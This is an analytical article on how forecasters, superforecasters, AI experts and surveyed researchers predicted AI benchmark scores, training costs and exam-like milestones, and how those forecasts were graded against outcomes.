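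Hypermind's forecasters gave a median of 72.5% for MMLU, below the 74.2% that a combination of two existing models would have reached. Steinhardt pointed this out in July, a month before their forecasts closed. A commenter on his post noted that Google's Flan-PaLM had scored 75.2% by October 2022. The final MMLU score was far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters considered plausible. The MATH score was inside their range, and because that range was narrower than his own, Steinhardt thought they had done better than he had on MATH.

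One entrant in the Hypermind contest suggested that its participants were less well informed than others, and wondered whether some had made their forecasts in the 2021 round, which also covered June 2023, and never updated them. Either could explain part of the miss, but the MATH forecasts had clearly changed since 2021, when the median for June 2023 was 21%.

The commenter had also abstained from forecasting on the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Another reader thought people with inside information should take part because that would make the forecasts more accurate. A third replied that employees and testers who had promised secrecy would break that promise by forecasting. If most insiders abstain, public forecasters can be well calibrated without knowing the most useful fact.

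Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal at the top, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. He ranked Hypermind last. The middle of this ranking is provisional because the tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023. Steinhardt judged its forecasts partly by comparing them with the forecasts for 2024 that Metaculus, one of the groups he was ranking, made a year later.

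### Checking the reasoning

In a review after the deadline, Steinhardt compared his reasons with what had happened. He put the gain on MATH at 18 points (the exact figure is 19.3) and divided it up as follows:

| Source of the MATH gain | Steinhardt's estimate, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 was trained on enough text for its size | +4 |
| GPT-4 was larger than Minerva | +5 |
| GPT-4 was trained on more text overall | +2 |
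| Extra training on the model's own correct solutions | +8 |
| Less extra training on mathematical text | −1 |

He had foreseen the first two, and guessed about 4 points for the first and 2 for the second. He had forgotten the third, which was that developers usually train larger models on more text.

The fourth and largest item was close to something Steinhardt had predicted. Lightman and colleagues had the model write solutions to MATH training problems, kept those that reached the right answer and trained the model on them. They did this only to get solutions laid out one step per line, but Steinhardt suspected that it also made the model better at reasoning. In an earlier experiment, a similar technique had raised another model's score on school arithmetic from 74% to 82%. He had expected gains from better chain-of-thought reasoning, but through better prompts, not further training.

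Steinhardt had expected training on more mathematical text than Minerva used, but Lightman and colleagues used 1.5 billion tokens, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. They considered their data better filtered, and GPT-4 may have seen a good deal of mathematics in its original training, so the estimated loss of 1 point from using less text is very uncertain. Steinhardt concluded that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respects.

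The breakdown is guesswork, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training data, but other published scores give a partial check. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives 42.2% as GPT-4's ordinary score on MATH. Minerva scored about 33% without voting, so GPT-4 was ahead by about 9 points before any extra training or voting. Steinhardt's four items other than the 8 points for training add up to 10, which is close. The 27 points between 42.2% and 69.6% came from extra training and from voting over 1,860 solutions to each problem. Voting had added almost 17 points to Minerva's score. If it did the same for GPT-4, the training added about 10, slightly more than Steinhardt's 8.

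The OpenAI paper was mainly about the improvement Steinhardt had ranked first, a better way of choosing among solutions. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each step of many solutions as right or wrong, then trained a second model to predict those marks. To rate a new solution, a program multiplied the predicted probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would get about 0.41. The program then submitted the answer from the highest-rated solution. This method scored 78.2%, which was 8.6 points higher than the 69.6% from voting. Steinhardt had found a gain of 8 points easy to imagine. He had been less confident about this method, doubting that an effective checker would be easy to build for problems as varied as those in MATH, or that researchers would seriously try within a year.

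However, the result did not count because Lightman and colleagues had used 4,500 of the benchmark's 5,000 test problems in training and measured all their scores on the other 500. Steinhardt's MATH forecast was therefore slightly too high, although researchers had found nearly every improvement he listed.

He was right about the speed of progress on MATH but wrong about MMLU. The MATH record rose at about 55% of the earlier rate he had calculated, close to his guess of 60%. MMLU scores rose by 18.9 points, when the undiscounted rate implied 14.4, so they rose at about 130% of the earlier rate rather than the 75% he had guessed. If he had applied his discount to the official record of 67.5%, he would have predicted 78%, which is 8 points too low. His actual forecast was more accurate because it started from a higher score, that of a hypothetical combination of Chinchilla and Minerva.

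Steinhardt gave himself a fairly good mark for MMLU because he had expected the gains to come from general improvements to language models. GPT-4 reached 86.4% with five solved examples in the prompt, without writing out its reasoning, looking up documents, or receiving special training for the test. Several known techniques would probably have raised the score, but nobody had formally reported results with them by June 2023. He concluded that forecasters should allow for obvious improvements that no one publishes and for training methods that companies use without reporting.

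### Which results counted

By August 2023, someone could have treated any of at least four scores as the current record on MATH. The table shows where each falls in Steinhardt's forecast. The last two percentiles are estimates based on those he published.

| Result | Score | Percentile in Steinhardt's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a special prompting method | 53.9% | below the 10th |
| GPT-4 with extra training and voting (the official result) | 69.6% | 41st |
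| The same model with a second model rating each step | 78.2% | about 64th |
| GPT-4 running code, with checks and voting | 84.3% | about 80th |

Zhou and colleagues cite the first figure as the previous record. They may have left out the OpenAI result because it covered only 500 of the test problems. A sample that small gives the score a standard error of about 2 points, so GPT-4's score on the full test could easily have matched Steinhardt's median of 73%. But if he had required a result on the full test, or if OpenAI had published its paper five weeks later, the outcome would have fallen just outside his 80% interval.

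In 2022 Steinhardt called it "a bit sketchy" to forecast a question that he would also judge, though he expected most cases to be clear. The rule against using test problems required him to exclude the 78.2% score. Accepting a score on 500 problems took more judgement, but this was reasonable, and developers later adopted the same problems as the MATH-500 sample.

The 84.3% result caused the most argument. It came out in August 2023, too late for the June deadline, but it raised the question of what should count in later years. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that can write a short program, run it, read the output and correct its work. With a single attempt at each problem, it scored 69.7%. Having the model check its answers with more code raised the score to 73.5%. Taking a vote over 16 solutions, with more weight given to those that had passed the check,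 raised it to 84.3%.

Code makes some problems trivial. In the earlier example about digits that add up to 4, a person has to count the cases systematically, while a program can test all 900 three-digit numbers. The commenter who defended the ban on calculators thought a score obtained this way would mostly measure the ability to set up a simple script.

Other readers objected to the ban. One thought calculators should count because nobody could stop real AI systems from using such tools. Another argued that the distinction was artificial, since the calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and a model could in principle contain a part that works like a calculator. The ban's defender answered that the human brain is also a kind of computer, yet exams that forbid calculators still allow mental arithmetic.

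Zhou and colleagues' results mostly support the claim that code changes what MATH measures. Compared with GPT-4 writing out its reasoning without code, Code Interpreter scored about 28 points higher in number theory, where trying every number often works, about 17 higher in geometry, and about 27 higher in intermediate algebra. Its programs used the sympy library most, which can solve equations and simplify formulas by itself. But allowing the model to run code only once added just 6.9 points compared with no code. Much of the benefit came from running code repeatedly and correcting mistakes, which a calculator alone could not do.

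Barring models from running code makes sense if the forecast is meant to compare them with the students in the original MATH paper, but less sense if it is meant to predict what AI systems will be able to do for their users, who can let them run code.

The larger problem for the forecasters was that the rule was hard to find. The comment that banned calculators appeared under a separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). Steinhardt seems not to have had the ban in mind in July 2022. He listed calculators among the ways to improve on Minerva and gave about even odds that someone would try a calculator if at least one industry laboratory published a paper on mathematics. Part of his forecast therefore rested on a method that the strict rule would have excluded.

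His 80% interval was wide enough to include the result under either rule, even at 84.3%. Such details matter much more for a narrow forecast. Hypermind's MATH median was 5.5 points below the official result, but it would have been 20 points below a record that included code.

### The Metaculus forecasts for 2024 and 2025

In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd also predicted scores two and three years ahead.

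| Date | MATH: Metaculus median | MATH: best reported score | MMLU: Metaculus median | MMLU: best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 83% | about 91% (estimate) | 88% | at least 86.4% |
| June 2025 | 88% | about 97% (on a sample of the test) | 93% | at least 92.3% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than those of the 2021 Hypermind crowd, whose MATH medians for the same dates were about 60 and 45 points too low. Part of the improvement was automatic, because the record was already 50% and a forecast at or above it could be at most 50 points too low. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to rise further.

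On MATH, the Metaculus medians were still about 8 points too low for 2024 and 9 points too low for 2025. The 2025 median implied that the best system would get 12% of the problems wrong, about four times the true figure of about 3%. The crowd had expected too much progress in the first year and too little in the next two. If code had counted, GPT-4 Code Interpreter would have passed the median for June 2024 ten months early. The 2025 forecast was too low even without code. Barnett's question, the one with the ban in its comments, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, 7 points above the median for the following June.

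The MMLU forecasts were more impressive. Steinhardt had singled out the crowd's median forecast of 93% for 2025 as especially interesting, because it meant that a single model would match specialists on written exams across dozens of fields. A commenter on his post thought it seemed high. The highest score listed by early 2025 was 92.3%, and LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, gives a similar 91.8% for OpenAI's o1. The forecast, made three years ahead, was within about a point of the best score on record. Errors in MMLU's questions kept scores from rising much further, which made forecasting easier, because a forecaster who expected models to master the test only had to guess the highest achievable score.

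## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, AI experts and superforecasters answered the same questions under the same rules. The XPT therefore allows a fairer comparison between knowledge of AI and general forecasting skill than the contests on Hypermind and Metaculus do. Steinhardt ranked the AI experts above the superforecasters while the benchmark questions were still open. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more.

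### How the tournament worked

AI benchmarks were a small part of the XPT. Its 172 questions covered AI, biological weapons and pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, and many concerned events decades away. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described horizons of under 3 years, 10 years, and 30 years or more. The organizers wanted to find out whether people who disagreed about the risk of human extinction could persuade one another. They also hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions, such as the best MATH and MMLU scores in 2024, to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

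Ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to this purpose because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for distant ones (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). The XPT therefore offered prizes for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, and on long-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The 2024 benchmark questions did not need reciprocal scoring, because the organizers could compare those forecasts with the actual scores.

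The tournament had four stages. Participants entered forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and each team wrote a summary of its main arguments. The median date of the forecasts was in July for the first stage and in October for the last. Nobody could change a forecast after 31 October.

Hadshar counts 80 of the 169 participants as superforecasters and 89 as experts, while other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The other accounts are probably right, because the superforecasters' published estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 appears to be based on 88 answers, too many for a group of 80.

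Far fewer people answered each AI question. On two questions about the arrival of very advanced AI, Hadshar counts between 27 and 34 superforecasters but 5 to 9 AI experts. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two people could have noticeably changed the experts' median. The forecaster who abstained from Hypermind's MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score did the same in the XPT.

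Participants' effort also varied. One, who comments online as sclmlw, found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages. Another, who comments as Dogiv, complained of careless answers, including forecasts that made an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Dogiv did not know whether the organizers had removed such answers from the results. Using a group's median limits the effect of a few absurd forecasts, but less so in a group of five.

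*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views on the largest questions during four months of discussion. The spread of superforecasters' median estimates for the date of advanced AI fell by 38%. The spread among the AI experts rose by 35%, but there were only about nine of them, so one person changing their mind could account for the rise.

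### The MATH and MMLU forecasts for 2024

The superforecasters sharply raised the upper end of their MATH forecast for 2024 during the tournament. In the first stage, their 95th percentile was 55%, meaning that they saw only a one-in-twenty chance of a higher score. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3%, less than five points lower, on 30 June 2022, around the time when many of them were entering these forecasts. By the final stage, their 95th percentile had risen to around 90%.

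In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt took the first-stage forecast as a sign of poor intuitions about AI, but he allowed for other explanations. Some superforecasters may have run out of time. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they heard about Minerva before the deadline. If so, the July gap between the groups mostly reflects who had heard about it.

The revision also shows that forecasters can learn quickly from a public forecasting error. One explanation written during the final stage cited Steinhardt's report on the Hypermind contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

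Steinhardt reports that the experts' final MATH forecast had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. His comparison with the August 2023 Metaculus forecasts, which had medians of 88.9% for MATH and 90.2% for MMLU, provides bounds on the other values. Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so that percentile must have been close to the Metaculus median, or about 90%.

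| Final forecast for 2024 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH median | below 80% | 80% |
| MATH 95th percentile | between 89% and 95% | 95% |
| Chance of a higher MATH score, according to Metaculus in 2023 | about 25% | about 15% |
| MMLU median | below 90% | below 90% |
| MMLU 95th percentile | about 90% | above 90% |
| Chance of a higher MMLU score, according to Metaculus in 2023 | about 50% | about 30% |

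Steinhardt found that the superforecasters left a wider gap than the experts between the median and the 95th percentile of their MATH forecasts. The experts' gap was 15 points and the superforecasters' 95th percentile was below 95%, so the superforecasters' median must have been below 80%.

If forecasters' 95th percentiles are well calibrated, a later, better-informed forecast should, on average, give about a 5% chance of a higher score. Metaculus gave chances of 15 to 50%, so Steinhardt concluded that the superforecasters had probably underpredicted progress and that the experts had probably been overconfident about the highest scores they thought possible. His own MATH forecast for 2024, made at about the same time, had almost the same median as the experts', 80.7%, but its 95th percentile was 97.5%, and Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of a higher score. He attributed the difference to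 practice at calibration, since novices tend to make their intervals too narrow.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had resolved 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes the institute's accuracy study and gives the probability each group assigned to four AI results.

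| Result | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH record for 2024 | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU record for 2024 | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY record for 2024 | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

QuALITY is a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long passages. The first three rows are best read as the probability of a score at least as high as the actual record, because with so many possible scores, 21.4% would be too high a probability for any exact one. If so, the MATH record fell at about the 79th percentile of the experts' forecast and the 91st percentile of the superforecasters'.

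A rough calculation supports this reading. A bell curve with the experts' median of 80% and 95th percentile of 95% gives a 21.4% chance of a MATH score above 87%, and 87% is fairly close to the estimated record of 91% in June 2024. The calculation also suggests that the institute used a record from around the middle of the year. Barnett's MATH question resolved at 94.8% in January 2025, and the same curve gives about a 5% chance of a score above that.

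These forecasts were far better than those of the 2021 Hypermind crowd. On all three tests, the outcome fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of both groups' forecasts. The experts came close on QuALITY, where they gave a nearly 50% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one.

There is still fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters' forecasts were too low, while the experts' forecasts are compatible with good calibration. A calibrated forecaster should on average give a 50% chance to a score at least as high as the one that occurs. Over the three tests, the experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%. If the outcomes were independent, calibrated forecasters would average 30% or less about 12% of the time, and 12% or less about 0.8% of the time. Both chances should be higher, because one strong model can raise all three records.

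Steinhardt's ranking of the experts above the superforecasters held up on these tests, but his more specific doubts were only partly confirmed. Metaculus had given the MMLU record an even chance of passing the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' forecast, and it reached about the 93rd. None of the three outcomes was near the top of the experts' distributions, so they cannot show whether the experts had underestimated the chance of very high scores.

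The International Mathematical Olympiad is a competition in which school students write full proofs for six new problems. People mark the proofs, so it is not an exam-style benchmark with a fixed answer key. XPT participants forecast the year in which an AI system would first win gold, and the table gives the probability that this would happen by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

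Both groups were surprised, but the experts had given the event almost four times the probability that the other group had. How much credit they deserve for this depends on the scoring rule. On the squared-distance rule, the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, almost as bad as the 0.95 for the other group's 2.3%. On the logarithmic rule, the scores are 2.5 and 3.8, a clearer advantage for the experts. Lower scores are better on both rules.

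The timing of the study also made the Olympiad question likely to show an underestimate, because the question could be settled by mid-2025 only if a system had won gold by then. Otherwise it would have remained open, and forecasters who expected a later date would have received no credit for being right so far. The Forecasting Research Institute includes the Olympiad in its averages for the four AI results, which are 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters. The three test scores are a fairer sample because their dates were fixed in advance.

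### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Despite the experts' advantage on AI, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of a bell curve, and the difference was not statistically significant.

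Climate technology helps to explain why. Both groups expected too much progress there, and the experts were further off.

| Climate technology in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

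In both fields, the experts expected faster progress in their own technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed, but people who choose to work on a technology may simply be optimistic about it. The XPT results cover too few technologies to distinguish these explanations, so the experts' lead on MATH and MMLU may not be due entirely to better knowledge.

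Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, so skill or effort did matter. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Considering many reasons for change can easily make a forecaster less accurate on such questions.

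The no-change rule would have greatly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Applied in July 2022, it would have given a forecast of 50.3% on MATH for June 2024, about 41 points too low. Its MMLU forecast would have been 67.5%, more than 20 points below the actual record, which was just under 90% judging by the superforecasters' percentiles.

Extrapolating past trends would have done better. Steinhardt had calculated past gains of about 2.9 points a month on MATH, which would have taken the record to 100% well before June 2024. That forecast is about 9 points too high, slightly closer than the experts' median of 80%. For MMLU he had settled on 1.2 points a month, which gives 96%, perhaps 7 points too high. Both results depend on the period used to measure the trend. A MATH trend calculated the day before Minerva appeared would have been almost flat.

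Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. Taking a median cancels errors in opposite directions, so it could not correct the AI forecasts by much because so many people had erred in the same direction.

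The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their views about long-run risk, which differed widely. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. The correlations between short-run accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

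One reason may be that the two camps' short-run forecasts differed little. The 2025 article on the tournament found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. If people with opposite views of 2100 expect similar things in 2024, the 2024 results provide little evidence about which view is right.

### The cost of the largest training runs

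The XPT's forecasts of spending on AI were less accurate than its final benchmark forecasts. Forecasters estimated how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. For 2024, Hadshar reports medians of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. The experts included people from other fields because few AI experts answered. About two-thirds of these experts specialized in AI or in existential risk generally.

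Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends, estimated that the largest reasonable training run in 2023 cost $60 million. Spending had reached the experts' median forecast for the end of 2024 a year early, and was already 70% above the superforecasters' median.

The forecasters expected growth after 2024 to fall even further below past rates. Hadshar calculated yearly growth from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050, using each group's 5th and 95th percentiles. The superforecasters' figures implied growth of 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts' implied 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch's range, based on historical trends, was 34% to 91%. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because Epoch's is an 80% interval for the growth rate itself, but the top of the experts' range is still well below the bottom of Epoch's.

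The tournament's report classed forecasts of less than $110 million for 2030 as low and collected the arguments for them. Starting from $60 million in 2023, the cost of a training run would stay below $110 million in 2030 only if it grew by less than about 9% a year. At Epoch's historical growth rates, it would pass $110 million in 2024 or 2025 and reach between $465 million and $5.6 billion by 2030. These are projections, not records of what developers spent, but even the lowest 2030 figure is more than four times the XPT's $110 million.

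Discussion seems to have made the experts less accurate. Their forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell after the two groups exchanged arguments, while the superforecasters' forecasts rose only slightly.

Teams that argued for low spending noted that the cost of the largest runs had stayed near $10 million for several years. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, from 2017, and Google's PaLM, from 2022, had cost roughly the same. GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, whereas an earlier trend implied that the largest experiment of 2021 would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. One team cited an analysis by the research group AI Impacts, which suggested that this earlier trend could last only a few more years. By 2023 or 2024, a single experiment would have cost about $200 billion, more than the total budget of even the largest companies.

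This was a good reason not to extrapolate the old trend, but it gave little support for forecasting spending near $35 million. The limit of $200 billion is 20,000 times $10 million, so a company could increase its spending many times over without approaching it. The participants who gave low forecasts mostly multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. The Hypermind forecasters of 2021 had likewise made their predictions during a pause, between GPT-3 and Gopher.

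Other arguments were economic or technical. One team wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over, pointing to cuts at Meta and Google. Another suggested that researchers might have been showing off with their recent spending. Several expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce the cost of training. But cheaper computing can also lead developers to buy more of it, and the superforecasters did not expect algorithms to improve especially fast. Their forecasts for the efficiency of training image classifiers implied gains of about 23 to 58% a year, at or below the bottom of Epoch's range for algorithms in general.

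Some participants drew a mistaken lesson from Chinchilla, which succeeded with fewer parameters and more training text than Gopher. Teams concluded that developers would build smaller models, run short of text and so use less computing power. One predicted that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. But the computing power needed for training depends on both model size and the amount of text, so a smaller model trained on more text does not necessarily need less. The teams' conclusion would follow only if the supply of text ran out very soon.

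Participants who expected higher spending pointed to competition between rich companies, the money to be made from AI products, and a possible race between the United States and China. Some followed the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report on the arrival of transformative AI predicted that spending would grow quickly until company budgets and the value of the results limited it. These arguments rested on what developers would pay if AI became more useful, and Epoch's estimate for 2023 fits them better than it fits a plateau.

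## Surveys that asked AI researchers about exam-like milestones

Steinhardt based his view of what machine-learning researchers expected on hallway conversations, but AI Impacts had surveyed hundreds of them directly. Its surveys, led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and asked when AI would be able to do various tasks, a few of which resemble exam questions. The forecasts are dates, not scores, so grading them requires deciding when AI first did each task. By the usual grading, the 2016 respondents did fairly well on the tasks closest to exams, apart from one very large error, and the 2022 respondents mostly gave dates several years too late.

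### Who answered

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Whom AI Impacts invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Authors at the same two conferences |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Authors at five AI conferences and in one journal |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Those for the later rounds come from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so the 2016 samples for single tasks were small, with 42 answers to the essay question and 45 to the question about the Putnam mathematics competition. In 2023 each task received about 250 answers.

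AI Impacts offered $50 for completing the 2023 survey, which took about 16 minutes, but nothing for being right, whereas Hypermind's contest paid for accuracy. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, reports that people who work in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Industry labs built most of the record-setting language models, so the survey may have missed some of the best-informed people. AI Impacts looked for this kind of bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

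### How the wording changed the answers

The surveys asked about timing in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of managing the task. The other half estimated the probability that AI would manage it by each of three set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

The two groups in the surveys often gave answers that did not match, although someone with a settled view would give matching answers to both versions. In 2016, researchers asked for a number of years gave AI an even chance of composing a Top 40 hit within 10 years, while those asked for a probability gave it a 27.5% chance over the same period. Patrick Levermore (2023), who graded the 2016 forecasts for AI Impacts' website, compared the two wordings on ten of the tasks. Asking for probabilities produced later forecasts on five, the same on three and earlier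 on two.

The gap between asking for years and asking for probabilities was wide for the most general question, about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, respondents asked for years put an even chance 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 for every task but by 2116 for every occupation, although occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that respondents may have read the occupation question as asking when employers would adopt AI, or that thinking about particular jobs first may have made them more cautious.

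The surveys give both wordings equal weight because it is unclear which gives better forecasts. The analysis fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rises over time. It then averages everyone's curves and takes the year in which the average reaches 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

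These choices matter for the 2016 survey's best-known forecast, of when AI could write a high-school history essay. The published figure, which combines both wordings, is 9.6 years, or 2026. Among respondents asked how many years it would take, the median answer was 7 years, or 2023, and this is the forecast that commentators have praised.

### The tasks closest to examinations

Five of the tasks test knowledge or reasoning roughly as an exam does:

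- Write an essay for a high-school history class that would get a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors.
- Answer simple factual questions, such as which poison oleander plants contain, better than an expert who can also use the internet.
- Do the same for open-ended factual questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when the microwave is on.
- Give good answers to questions that have no definite answer, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor.
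- Do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates.

None of the surveys asked about a bar exam, a medical licensing exam or any other professional exam. The closest question was when AI could replace surgeons, which depends on much more than passing a test.

The table gives the year by which respondents thought AI would have an even chance of being able to do each task. The last two forecast columns come from Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), an essay in the magazine Asterisk that graded the first two surveys. The dates on which AI managed the tasks are also his, except for the Putnam.

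| Task | 2016, both wordings | 2016, Alexander's figure | 2022, Alexander's figure | AI managed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Simple factual questions | 2023 | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 | 2022 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Questions without a definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Putnam competition | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |

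Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 expected all but six of 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. These five tasks are not among the six, so respondents expected all of them to be feasible by 2033.

ChatGPT is the evidence that AI met the milestones for the three kinds of factual question. OpenAI released it in November 2022, less than four months after the 2022 survey closed. Alexander's date of 2023 for the essay milestone fits the release of GPT-4 in March of that year. According to Planned Obsolescence, GPT-4 does fairly well even in college classes.

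AI had not yet reached the Putnam milestone when Alexander wrote. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human entrant scored 90. The 2016 respondents' forecast was therefore about 25 years too late, by far their largest error on an exam-like task, while the 2022 respondents' forecast was only about two years too late.

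It is uncertain what changed researchers' minds about the Putnam. Minerva's large gain on MATH may have influenced some respondents to the 2022 survey, but only those who answered after Google published it on 30 June. The 2016 respondents may have thought of the Putnam as close to mathematical research, which they also expected to be decades away for AI. Even in 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics by 2050, but AI systems did so in 2026.

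### Deciding when AI has done a task

Alexander used three judges and called his own grading hard and subjective. By his count, the 2016 respondents predicted six tasks too early and six too late, with no overall bias. Their predictions were rarely far off, and he described their accuracy as "mind-boggling", giving the essay task as his main example.

Levermore graded the same list a few months earlier and agreed with Alexander on 31 of the 32 tasks, all except the essay. Levermore finished on 1 March 2023, two weeks before GPT-4 came out, which may explain the difference. But the wording of the essay task is also open to interpretation. "High grades" depend on the teacher, and passing a plagiarism detector depends on which programs count. In 2016 a plagiarism detector was a program that looked for copied passages, and a language model can pass that test easily. A judge who includes newer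 programs that try to recognize AI-written text would set a higher bar.

The surveys' definition of success also makes it harder to say when a milestone was reached. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, should it choose to. Both graders, however, mostly looked for public demonstrations. If GPT-4 could write a good essay in March 2023, then under a strict reading of the definition the essay became feasible in 2022 or earlier. By the same reasoning, the Putnam became feasible by late 2024.

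The full wording of the factual-questions task requires the system to find its answers on the internet, but ChatGPT could not search the web when it was released and answered from what it had learned in training. Both graders still counted the task as done. That is reasonable if only the quality of the answers matters, but anyone who insists on the search would need to cite a later system.

Even a single grader can be inconsistent about whether AI has reached a milestone. In his table for the 2016 survey, Alexander lists AI as having learned to transcribe accented speech in 2022 and to reconstruct a scene from video in 2021, but in his table for the 2022 survey he lists both tasks as not yet done.

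Small disagreements of this kind can change how accurate a forecast looks. Levermore gave the 2016 respondents an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. He took the probabilities they had given for about the time of his grading and rounded them down to 10%, 50% or 90%. For the essay, the median answers were a 10% chance within 2 years and a 50% chance within 7, so he counted the forecast at 5.5 years as 10%. He judged that AI had not yet managed the essay, which gave a squared error of 0.01. Alexander had used the essay to show how accurate the respondents were, but if Levermore had agreed with him that AI had managed it, the error would have been 0.81, and the average over all 32 tasks would have risen by 0.025, to between 0.23 and 0.24.

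Levermore estimated that the respondents expected AI to manage about 9 of the 32 tasks by then, and he judged that it had managed 10. The respondents were therefore close on the overall pace, but the evidence that they knew which tasks would come first is weaker. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, or 9 in 32, would have had a Brier score of about 0.22, almost the same as the respondents' 0.21. Levermore's rounding puts the respondents at a disadvantage, so they probably knew somewhat more than this comparison implies. When he reassigned their forecasts to tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31.

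He also tested whether the respondents had been too optimistic or too pessimistic in general. Multiplying all of their waiting times by 1.5 gave a score of 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 gave 0.29. Both scores are worse than the original score, so a uniform correction in either direction would not have helped.

### Language ahead of forecast, games behind

Levermore and Planned Obsolescence both found that AI had progressed faster in language and programming than researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected, and more slowly in games and robotics.

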